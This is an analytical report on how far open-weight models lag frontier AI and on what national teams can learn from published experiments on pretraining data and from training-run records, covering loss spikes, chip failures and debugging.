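Lags on particular abilities tend to be longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity index in October, between OpenAI's March (157) and April (162) models. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute made its own measurements in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the lag had narrowed from the 6–10 months of most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)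 instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
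| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

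The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some developers tune their models to public tests. All these figures omit models that the leaders have trained but not released, so the true lags are probably longer.

### What a lag implies about talent

A model can trail by only a few months despite using far less training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index as Grok 4 had six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninetieth of its speculative estimate for Grok 4.

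A rough calculation gives the lag to expect from compute alone. If the leader's compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods stay fixed, a follower with a tenth of that compute would trail by about 18 months. If shared progress continues at the rate Mertens and colleagues estimated, about 3.4-fold a year, and the follower can use all of it, the lag falls to about 10 months. Most measured lags are shorter than that, even though some followers have less than a tenth of the leader's compute.

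Moonshot's short lag may be partly due to skill. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, attributes the success of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to good execution on known methods, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. If that is right, Moonshot has excellent engineers, but its lag isn't evidence that they could have found those methods first. Distillation, tuning to public tests and the leaders' delays in releasing models would also shorten a lag, even without exceptional staff, and the measurements can't separate these effects from the effect of skill.

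Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, yet its open-weight model Ergo trailed by twice as long as Moonshot's. More compute evidently doesn't guarantee a shorter lag. But a company may choose not to give away its best model, so Ergo's lag is weak evidence about the quality of Amazon's researchers.

A new national team shouldn't expect to lag by only three or four months. These estimates use the best open-weight model from anywhere in the world on a given day, and the developers of those models have trained many others before.

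Thompson, who co-wrote the secret-sauce study, also co-wrote a paper that predicts a shrinking gap. A brief on that paper, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), describes its comparison of a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a developer whose budget stays at $1,000. The leader pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in compute improves its predictions less, and the poorer developer eventually almost catches up. This is compatible with compute having a large effect today. With β at 0.79, a model that scores 50% would drop about 19 points if it lost nine tenths of its compute, but a model that scores 98% would drop only about two. According to the brief, such convergence may partly reflect the ceiling of the test, and small differences can still matter between rivals. The calculation also assumes that the poorer developer has the same data and algorithms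 as the leader, so it excludes any shortage of know-how.

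## Controlled experiments on training data

Ablations that change only the training text can separate the effect of a developer's data from the effect of its engineers, which regressions on finished models can't do. If the models' scores differ by more than chance would produce, the data explains the difference.

Until 2024 such tests were hard to compare because each team used its own model and settings. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) standardized both, provided a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens of raw web text, and reported 416 baseline experiments. With 7-billion-parameter models trained on 280 billion tokens, changing the details of the quality filter raised the score on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 35% to 44%. A model of that size trained on the final dataset scored 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. Also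 in 2024, the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of filtered English web text. Both collections are free, so a newcomer no longer has to start from a raw crawl. But a country that wants text in its own language, or text newer than 2024, still has to repeat most of the steps.

### From web pages to usable text

Most open datasets begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by a program that follows links. The archive has gaps because site owners can block such crawlers and a general crawl doesn't seek out the best scientific or educational sites. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open American models of that name, describes a separate crawl from hand-picked lists of such sites. In a small test, text from this crawl raised scores by about two points on mathematics and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with ordinary web text.

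The program that then extracts the text from each page can leave menus in or scramble the tables. In *DataComp-LM*, replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with the output of either of two better extractors raised average scores by at least 2.5 points. Later improvements have been smaller. In *AICC* (2025), using a small language model to mark which parts of a page to keep raised scores by 1.08 points over a standard extractor, with the same filtering and deduplication. But average scores can hide extraction errors. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found that extractors with similar results on standard language tests differed by up to 10 percentage points on questions about tables and 3 on a programming test. To catch such errors early, someone with a sense of what the model will need has to read the extracted pages.

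A classifier guesses each page's language and gives a confidence score, and developers discard pages that score below a chosen minimum. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extended FineWeb's methods to over 1,000 languages. They tested their choices in nine languages, using a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model for each. The best minimum was above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian. For Swahili it was about 0.3, and even that discarded nearly 65% of the pages.

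Mislabelled pages are a bigger problem for rare languages with a common relative. Suppose a language has a thousandth as many pages as its relative, and the classifier mislabels 1% of the relative's pages as the rarer language. The collection then contains ten false pages for every genuine one. Penedo and colleagues report that false pages sometimes make up over 90% of such a collection. They removed many of them with lists of words that are common in one language and rare elsewhere. *CommonLID* (2026), a set of hand-labelled web text in 109 languages, shows that earlier tests overstated classifiers' accuracy for many languages, so a team can't rely on the published figures.

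The web also contains many copies of the same text. The *Olmo 3* team first removed identical pages, which they found by comparing a short numerical fingerprint of each page. They then looked for pages that share most of their word sequences, and finally for long passages that recur, such as footers.

| Stage in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web pages left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rules against spam and gibberish, and removal of other languages | 38.8 billion |
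| After removal of identical pages | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-identical pages | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Removing every duplicate loses information, because pages with a few copies tend to be better than pages with none or with thousands. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each page had and put back extra copies of the better groups, up to ten of each, which generally raised scores. The choice of deduplication algorithm mattered less, and two algorithms gave results within 0.2 points of each other in *DataComp-LM*.

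### Choosing pages and proportions

A quality filter is usually a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. *DataComp-LM* compared several kinds, including one that asks a language model whether a page is useful. The best was a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of words and was trained on carefully chosen examples. Human ratings of page quality were of little use. More complex methods don't reliably help. For example, *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a model that picks the cleaning steps for each page separately, and a version with 4 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 0.6 billion. Engineers therefore can't rely much on intuition, and much of the skill lies in designing tests that can correct it.

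The team must also decide how much of each kind of text to include. *Olmo 3* trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, on different mixtures. It fitted a formula that predicts scores from the proportions and used it to find the mixture with the best predicted scores. Its rule of thumb was five models per source, so 24 topics would need 120 models. By the 6ND formula, training all 120 would take about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of the compute for Arcee's Trinity Large.

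Experiments with tiny models can still mislead. These models answer mathematics and programming questions no better than chance, so the developers measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. The best mixture contained more science and software pages and improved average performance, but performance fell on 13 of 54 tasks. When new sources arrived during the work, the developers avoided starting again by freezing the existing mixture, treating it as a single source and testing only how to combine it with the new material.

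They limited most sources to about four to seven repetitions. Within each topic, they dropped the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, which worked better than including one copy of every page above a quality threshold.

### Text that models write

Good web text is limited, so developers now have models rewrite it, for example as questions and answers. DatologyAI, an American company that sells data curation, reported some of the largest gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). The company trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each. The average score over 14 tests was 63.7% with its synthetic data, against 56.6% with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and 61.1% with Nvidia's synthetic data. The model trained on DatologyAI's data reached the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens, 7.7 times faster.

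RedPajama is a weak baseline, so the 2.7-fold speed-up over Nvidia's data is a better indication of what DatologyAI's skill adds. Even that figure excludes the compute used for rewriting. DatologyAI also rewrote pages from a better-filtered collection than RedPajama, so some of the gain may come from the choice of pages.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) separated these factors more carefully in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, normally half original web text and half rewritten text, and varied one ingredient at a time. Training on the best web collection alone gave a score of 13.8 on their scale. Rewriting pages as mathematical problems raised the score to 15.3, but several established styles, including a Wikipedia-like one, did worse than the web collection. Using a rewriting model with 27 billion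 parameters instead of 1 billion lowered the score to 14.8. Leaving out the original web text usually hurt performance, especially on everyday common sense.

They also found a case where a quality check would have favored the worse source of training data. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, while only 68% of the outputs from SmolLM2, a small open model, contained a complete solution. SmolLM2's text nevertheless trained better models. Qwen 3 wrote nearly everything to the same template, and 7,619 of 10,000 outputs opened with the same word.

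The final dataset of 486 billion tokens took 14,700 chip-hours to generate, or about an hour and a half on a national cluster of 10,000 chips. An earlier method that used a 70-billion-parameter model took 352,000 chip-hours to generate 400 billion tokens. The hard part for a country is finding out which instructions and which small model to use, not getting enough chips. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in their experiments to find out.

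It is less clear whether better data raises the level a model can finally reach or only helps it reach the same level sooner. If it only saves time, a richer rival can match the result by training longer on ordinary text. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) separates the two effects in theory, but its experiments only cover models of up to 1.1 billion parameters.

### The last phase of pretraining

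Developers save their best material for the end of pretraining, a phase they often call midtraining. For Olmo 3, this phase used 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. *Olmo 3* tested each candidate source by continuing to train a model on 5 billion tokens of it plus 5 billion of web text, and usually compared the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It ran 80 such tests on 25 mathematics sources and kept five of the sources. It also tested complete mixtures in five rounds, between the first and last of which the mathematics score rose from 47.4 to 57.1 and the programming score from 23.4 to 27.7.

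No mixture was best at everything. A version without mathematics, code and reasoning data scored 27.5 on mathematics. A version that concentrated on those data scored 60.8, but it scored about seven points lower than the final mixture on general question answering.

Small mistakes at this stage can seriously harm a model's performance. When the team included the special markers that open and close a turn in a chat, the model began printing them in its answers, and its score on school mathematics fell from 49 to 0. Test questions can also slip into the training data and inflate the scores, a problem known as contamination. Some popular datasets contained complete test sets, and the first version of the team's detection tool missed one of them because of a processing error.

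Licences can also be an obstacle, though a skilled team can sometimes work around them. One useful mathematics dataset was restricted because its makers had used Meta's Llama models. The *Olmo 3* developers used Qwen 3 and the original instructions to rewrite the same kind of web pages, and the resulting dataset worked at least as well in their tests.

### What it costs to respect opt-outs

Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl obeys that file on the day it visits, but many owners have added restrictions since. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what a model loses if its developer honours the newer restrictions as well. They worked at EPFL and ETH Zurich, the Swiss universities behind the national model Apertus.

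Researchers removed every site that had opted out by January 2025 from an educational web collection, which cut it by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the removed sites and one without. The models averaged 42.5% and 42.8% respectively on ten general tests, a difference well within chance. Removing another 1,158 news publishers left the average at 42.6%. One reason the scores barely changed is that other sites republish much of the same material. The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims designed to mislead.

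The clearest loss was in medicine. For a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text, adding the excluded medical sites to the next 100 billion tokens raised its score on one medical test from 61.4% to 63.0% and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The same addition made almost no difference to a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total. A larger model trained for longer might therefore lose more than these results suggest, but Fan and colleagues do not establish how the gap changes with model size.

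The results are reassuring for a state that requires developers to honour opt-outs, because a general model loses little performance. The government could license medical and scientific publishers instead of weakening its copyright law. But compliance doesn't remove all protected text, since copies of New York Times articles remained on other sites. A law that required permission for every page could remove most of the web instead of 8%, and the Swiss experiments don't estimate how that would affect a model.

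### Fifty billion tokens in a small language

A country with 50 billion clean tokens in its own language would have more text than is available in most languages. In *FineWeb2*, only 203 of 1,868 language-script pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and in 70% of the pairs most documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

The national text, used once, would make up 0.3% of a 17-trillion-token training run like Trinity Large's. Using it four times would provide 200 billion tokens, or about 1.2% of the run, and using it seven times would raise its share to only 2.1%.

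The government could train a model on the national text alone. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so 200 billion tokens suit a model with 10 billion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11), or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could finish in 50 minutes, so the main limit on such a model is the amount of text.

A multilingual model avoids much of this problem because it can learn chemistry or programming from English and apply it in another language. Local text is then needed mainly for the language itself and for topics that only local people write about. The timing of the local text in the training run matters as well as its share of the data. If the last phase of training were 100 billion tokens long, 10 billion tokens of the best local text would make up a tenth of it.

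A small test model that draws on all 50 billion tokens of the national text may never train on the same page twice, so it can't show whether repetition does harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) recommends shrinking scarce sources in proportion to the number of training tokens, so that small tests repeat them as often as the final run will. A test with a hundredth of the final run's tokens would use 500 million tokens of the national text.

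Translation is another way to get more text. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated about 100 billion tokens of good English web text into 36 languages. For Maltese, this produced 182 times as much text as the largest comparable native collection. They trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text needed 28 billion tokens to match the final score of those trained on native text, and ended about 15% higher.

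That result is biased toward translation. The English source was filtered more strictly than the native text, which Idahl and colleagues acknowledge could alone explain the gain. Many tests in these languages are also translated from English. On Norwegian idioms and questions from the national broadcaster's quizzes, the model trained on native text scored higher throughout training. Human judges who compared the fluency of the models' writing preferred the native-text model in five of six languages, although there were only 482 judgements, about half of them for Swedish. The researchers also trained each model only once and didn't test the languages with the least text.

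Combining the two kinds of text looks more promising. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) describes models trained first on translated text and then on a little native text. With 2.5 billion native tokens, the Tamil models predicted native text better than models trained on 5 billion native tokens and no translations. But Indonesian models trained on native text still scored 3 to 11 points higher at recognising abusive language, which depends heavily on culture.

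Local experts can still improve on an automatic pipeline. *FineWeb2* produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, but some datasets built by specialists in a single language beat it. A government could employ such specialists for a small fraction of the price of a cluster.

### How far small tests can be trusted

Nearly all this evidence comes from models far below the frontier. The table uses the 6ND formula for one model from each experiment.

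| Experiment | Model and tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Effect of changing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion, 1.7 trillion | 1.5 × 10^22 | About 2 points on medical questions |
| *DataComp-LM* | 7 billion, 280 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 35% to 44% on MMLU |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion, 180 billion | 8.6 × 10^21 | 56.6% to 63.7% on average |
| Idahl and colleagues | 2.15 billion, 100 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | About 15% higher scores |
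| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion, 21 billion | 1.5 × 10^20 | 13.8 to 15.3 |

The largest of these used about 1/90 of the compute for Trinity Large and less than 1/50,000 of the compute for a 10^27 FLOP run. Some newer work is even smaller. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares repetition with paraphrasing in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters.

There is some evidence that rankings of data curation methods carry over from small models to larger ones. In *DataComp-LM*, the scores of ten methods at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores at 7 billion. The correlation between scores at 3 billion and 7 billion was 0.98. But results don't always carry over between stages of training. The topic proportions that did best in small tests for Olmo 3's pretraining brought no benefit in the last phase.

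Because these experiments are small, newcomers can practice with little compute. *FineWeb2* trained 207 models on 29 billion tokens each to choose its filter settings. A 10,000-chip cluster could perform the same number of operations in less than four hours. A country that already has a cluster can run thousands of such tests, provided it has people who know what to try.

### Data that a state must buy or build

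Public text isn't the main obstacle for a country that wants a competent general model. The cleaned pool behind Olmo 3 contains 9.3 trillion tokens, and FineWeb is larger. Their sizes can't be added, because both draw on Common Crawl and share many pages. A 17-trillion-token run may therefore need a lot of synthetic text. Arcee hired DatologyAI to supply over 8 trillion tokens of it, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

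The later stages of training need scarcer data. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes the most useful midtraining data as often proprietary or rare, and post-training examples as slow and expensive to write by hand. The company makes money from this scarcity, but its description matches what these stages require.

Expert-written data is the easiest kind to buy. If a developer wants 20,000 difficult problems with full solutions, and each takes a specialist five hours at $100 an hour, the bill is $10 million. That is a thirtieth of the $300 million that 10,000 chips might cost. A developer with enough money can get this data in subjects with many English-speaking specialists. This is harder for national law or medicine in a language with few speakers, where there may be only a few hundred suitable people.

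Records of what users ask and where the answers disappoint them are harder to obtain, because developers collect them by running popular services. The *Olmo 3* team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, when training its quality filter. But a fixed collection becomes outdated, and it reflects other developers' users. A government could collect its own records by putting a model into public services, with the users' consent, even if the model's first version is mediocre.

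A program can generate puzzles and mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and check the answers. In a small *Olmo 3* test, about 250 million tokens of solutions to such tasks, written by OpenAI models, raised mathematics and programming scores by one or two points. Training an agent requires a whole environment, such as a working copy of an accounting system with invoices to process and a program that checks the books. If that program accepts a wrong result, training will reward the error thousands of times. Building environments therefore requires people who know the job as well as people who can write the software.

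Public code offers a partial substitute. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes how a model can start from a finished program and invent the plans and steps an agent might have used to write it. This expands an average project from about 4,900 tokens to 12,100. The invented steps are easy to generate, but they may not match how the work was done.

This stage takes modest compute at Olmo's level. Olmo's developers extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 chips. A country with a large cluster could do far more of this training than it has good tasks for. The state may be its most distinctive source of tasks. Tax offices, courts and hospitals have decades of real cases with known outcomes, and foreign developers can't easily buy these records. Officials would first have to remove personal details, and specialists would have to turn the cases into tasks with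 dependable checks.

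## Records of training runs: what experienced pretraining engineers do

A team with a good dataset still has to train a model on it, using thousands of chips in a run too expensive to repeat. A few developers have published detailed accounts of this work, including their mistakes and failed approaches. These accounts are the best evidence of what experienced pretraining engineers do and how much a new team could learn by reading.

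### Testing small and predicting large

Engineers start work long before the training run, and most teams begin with another team's design. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's architecture, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. Teams then run ablations. Hugging Face ran over 100, many of which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. Each of these runs took a day and a half on eight chips.

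Hugging Face used 161,280 chip-hours for ablations and debugging and 276,480 for the main run. The main run took 63% of the total, compared with 10–12% at OpenAI and Zhipu AI. The gap is partly because the Hugging Face total leaves out post-training and the company's earlier models. A team that inherits a proven recipe probably also needs far fewer experiments.

An ablation usually ends in a small difference in loss, which engineers convert into compute to see whether it matters. Reflection, the American company behind the Beam model, tests each change on a ladder of models with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. As *Beam Model Technical Report* explains, it first fits a curve to the results of the existing recipe:

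L = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is training compute, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant a sets the scale, and b is negative because loss falls as compute grows. Suppose c is 1.5, b is −0.1, and the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.0. A change to the recipe lowers the loss by 1%, to 1.98, so the part of the loss that compute can remove falls from 0.50 to 0.48. The old recipe would need (0.48/0.50)^(1/−0.1), or about 1.5, times as much compute to match this.

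Reflection disregards any change worth less than 5% of compute, because chance can produce a gain of that size. In the example, 5% of compute corresponds to a loss difference of 0.0024, so a team that measures carelessly can't tell whether a gain came from the change or from chance.

The same kind of curve predicts the loss of the final run. Marin, an open research project that publishes its experiments as they run, registered a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model before training it. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. By the numbers above, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to about 8% of compute. Engineers can also compare the run with the forecast while there is still time to stop it.

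### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high makes training unstable. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Engineers find the best values of both for small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, which have no connection with Moonshot's Kimi K2. Their developers found that the best learning rate, η, falls with the square root of the number of active parameters:

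η ∝ N^(−1/2)

The 7-billion-parameter model had a learning rate of 3 × 10^−4. The rule divides that rate by the square root of the increase in model size. The 32-billion-parameter model is 4.6 times as large, so the rule gives 3 × 10^−4/√4.6, or 1.4 × 10^−4, close to the 1.5 × 10^−4 used in training.

They first planned to give their largest model the same batch size as DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on a similar number of tokens. They then tested the plan on three small models. Halving the batch size lowered training loss by roughly 3–5%, but on text outside the training data the gain was at most 1.1%, and one of the three models did slightly worse. They halved the batch size anyway, though another team could reasonably have kept the published value.

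### Spreading the model across chips

The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters in total. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter, its latest correction and two running averages. That comes to about 6 terabytes. Each chip in the cluster has 141 gigabytes, so storing these values alone takes at least 43 chips.

Engineers combine several ways of dividing training across chips. In data parallelism, different chips process different parts of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between chips, which then have to exchange results inside every layer. Expert parallelism puts the experts, or sub-networks, of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. The K2-Horizon engineers kept the heaviest exchanges within servers of eight chips, where the connections are fastest. Reflection used 64 of the 72 connected chips in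 each rack and kept the rest as spares.

A poor arrangement slows the run without producing an error message. At Reflection, one small routine occupied so much of each chip that it delayed network traffic, and replacing it cut the time per step by 10%. Even so, Beam's chips reached only 21% of their peak speed in steady running, while Hugging Face reached about 30% with a simpler model and different chips. Reaching 40% of peak speed on a national cluster would be a very good result for a new team.

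### Chips that fail

All the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that each fail once in five years on average. If a cluster has 100,000 chips with one link each, the first failure should come after about 26 minutes (5 years × 8,760 hours per year ÷ 100,000 links). Engineers therefore save checkpoints (complete copies of the model's state) and keep spare machines ready.

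*OPT* (2022) gives an early account of pretraining engineers' work. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, replaced over 100 machines in two months, and released the engineers' logbook. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an open model of the same size whose training went much more smoothly. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) cites 7.76 interruptions a day for Meta's 2024 model, Llama 3 405B. *LLM360 K2* (2025) covers a smaller run on 480 chips.

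| Run | Interruptions per week |
|---|---|
| OPT-175B | about 12 |
| BLOOM | 1 to 2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 54 |
| LLM360 K2 | about 1 |
| Beam, 6,144 chips | 36 |

The counts only roughly compare, since those for BLOOM cover chip failures and those for Beam cover every recovery.

Recovering well from interruptions takes skill. After a typical interruption, Beam's training resumed within ten minutes but took most of another hour to regain full speed. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection adjusted its alerts, its checkpoint schedule and its detection of faulty hardware. The share of time that contributed to the finished model then rose from 73% to 92%, though the earlier share would have been about 81% if the cluster had not spent 1.7 days on other work. The fixes still provided nearly 15% more useful computing, equivalent to adding about 900 chips, which would cost $27 million at $30,000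 each.

Habits learned on small clusters can mislead engineers on large ones. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a 256-chip cluster in which restarting the training processes fixed 73% of failures. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7% of failures. Chips and links that slow down are harder to find than those that stop completely. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion.

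New clusters cause further problems. The developers of Salamandra, a Spanish family of models, began training before their cluster was in regular service. According to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), this made faulty chips and maintenance stops more likely, and once the cluster opened to other users, each new job had to wait in a queue.

### When the loss jumps

Loss spikes require more judgement than broken chips, because waiting is sometimes the right response. The usual remedy, published in 2022, is to return to an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data. Google's engineers did this when PaLM had about twenty spikes, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts. Meta's engineers tried more drastic changes on OPT-175B, including a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), which they soon abandoned.

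In 2025, Marin struggled for a long time with loss spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model. The spikes were far more frequent than in the project's 8-billion-parameter model. The team shared a plot and, according to Marin's running log, got contradictory advice. Some people thought the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted thought it was probably fine. The engineers capped the size of the corrections more tightly, then capped the updates, and then, on an outside researcher's suggestion, skipped suspicious updates altogether. At best, these measures made the spikes smaller. After 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable, and a newer optimiser called Muon only delayed them.

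The Marin team concluded that the loss spikes came from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Attention compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others, and the resulting scores can grow until training becomes unstable. QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling queries and keys to a standard size. The team added it and kept the trained weights. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, a tiny part of a 6.4-trillion-token run, and the spikes disappeared. The team lost more to engineering time and discarded test runs than to the recovery itself.

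QK-Norm had already been published, and Marin's engineers had considered it, but they left it out because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. Raschka notes in *QK-Norm* that the best published comparison he could find also changed something else, so it's unclear how much QK-Norm contributed. The learning rate may also have contributed to the problem. Marin used 7 × 10^−4, nearly five times the rate for the K2-Horizon model of that size, and the team concedes that better tuning might have made QK-Norm unnecessary.

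Moonshot made Muon work on a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. To keep attention scores from growing too large, it used QK-Clip, which records the largest score in each part of the model and scales down the query and key weights there if the score exceeds a threshold (*One QK Channel, Many Sources*, 2026). Researchers had published on the danger of large attention scores by 2023, but Moonshot had to develop this remedy and test the threshold itself. Other teams can now copy it, though it may not work everywhere. In small tests reported in *Musec* (2026), training with Muon and QK-Clip still oscillated at a high learning rate and sometimes failed.

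The largest K2-Horizon model had a loss spike that was harder to get past. Near step 199,500 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from a checkpoint just before the jump. Six of the replays reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there again. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the replay passed that point without a spike. This rollback repeated 3,500 steps, or about 117 billion tokens, which was 0.8% of the run. A similar problem appeared a thousand steps later, and the run resumed more than 40 times from one checkpoint before going back to an earlier one solved it. The engineers took the idea of rolling back from the literature, but they had to find out for themselves how far back to go.

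Bad text alone can't explain such spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that PaLM's engineers fed the same data to other checkpoints and saw no spike. In the K2-Horizon episode, the same steps likewise caused a spike from one checkpoint but not from an earlier one. Engineers get almost no warning. The Marin team noticed that unusually large corrections tended to precede spikes, but the K2-Horizon team found a clear signal only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun.

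Other oddities are harmless. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 sudden, regular drops in the loss during each phase of training. The engineers traced them to duplicate texts at the same position in each of the 16 portions of the data and confirmed that they did no damage. A less experienced team might have stopped the run.

### Faults that cause no spike

SmolLM3's loss fell smoothly for the first trillion tokens, and its test scores rose. But when Hugging Face compared SmolLM3 with saved checkpoints of its older 1.7-billion-parameter model, the new model was doing worse at the same stage of training, despite being larger and having better data.

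The engineers had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, so they suspected tensor parallelism, which the smaller model hadn't needed. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and the version with it did worse. Chips that shared a matrix had all started from the same random seed, which made their initial values correlated. The team had a fix, a couple of lines of code, within a day of noticing the gap. The restart and debugging took 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as many as the main run. The error was in the team's own software, so the team couldn't have learned of it from a paper. It found the error because it had kept old checkpoints and tested its other changes separately.

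The same run had already slowed down within hours of its launch because the 24 terabytes of training data had overfilled the shared storage. After the engineers moved the data to local disks, sharp slowdowns continued, even on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. Shortening the planned run from about 3 million steps to 32,000 made the slowdowns smaller. The program that supplied the data was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so the short ablations had never exposed the problem. The team switched to an older program, which made the loss noisier. This reminded the engineers of a shuffling bug from years before, and they fixed the noise by reshuffling the data, which took about an hour.

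Marin repeated the final phase of training because of problems with its data. The data accidentally included the questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This lowered the model's GSM8K score to about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model, because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. The engineers had already removed the file from their preparation code, but the cluster still held an old copy. They also found that poor shuffling had put related texts in the same batches. The second attempt raised the GSM8K score from 55% to 69% and a programming score from 29% to 43%. Both remedies, removing test questions from the training data and shuffling it better, were standard knowledge. Repeating the phase took 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the total used to train the finished model.

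### The price of three days

Marin's repeated phase took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would need about three days to do that much computation at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. Losing three days on such a cluster wastes 147,456 chip-hours (3 × 24 × 2,048), more than half of what SmolLM3's main run used.

At $2 per chip-hour, the three lost days would cost $295,000, less than four months' pay for an engineer who costs $1 million a year. On a national cluster of 10,000 chips, the same three days would cost $1.4 million, so an experienced engineer who prevented one such loss a year would more than cover their own cost.

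These were capable teams, however, and a large cluster can absorb the loss of a sixth of a run. For a new team, the bigger danger is a fault that nobody notices. Hugging Face estimated that if it had not restarted its run, it would probably have produced a model no better than its predecessor at almost twice the cost.

### Skills that newer methods require

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router decides which experts process each token. If it sends too many tokens to a few experts, the others learn little, and the chips that hold the busy experts delay the rest. Reflection corrects the router slightly after each training step. Corrections of a constant size can make routing unstable late in training, so the company shrank them over time. By the end, the busiest expert had only 4% more work than it would have had under an even split.

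With good monitoring, such runs can have few or no loss spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes tracking individual experts in detail and reports one spike in the whole run, and Arcee's Trinity Large had none. But a stable run at one model size doesn't guarantee one at another. The K2-Horizon team rolled back its 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model 5 times in 1.1 million steps and its largest model 40 times in 450,000 steps.

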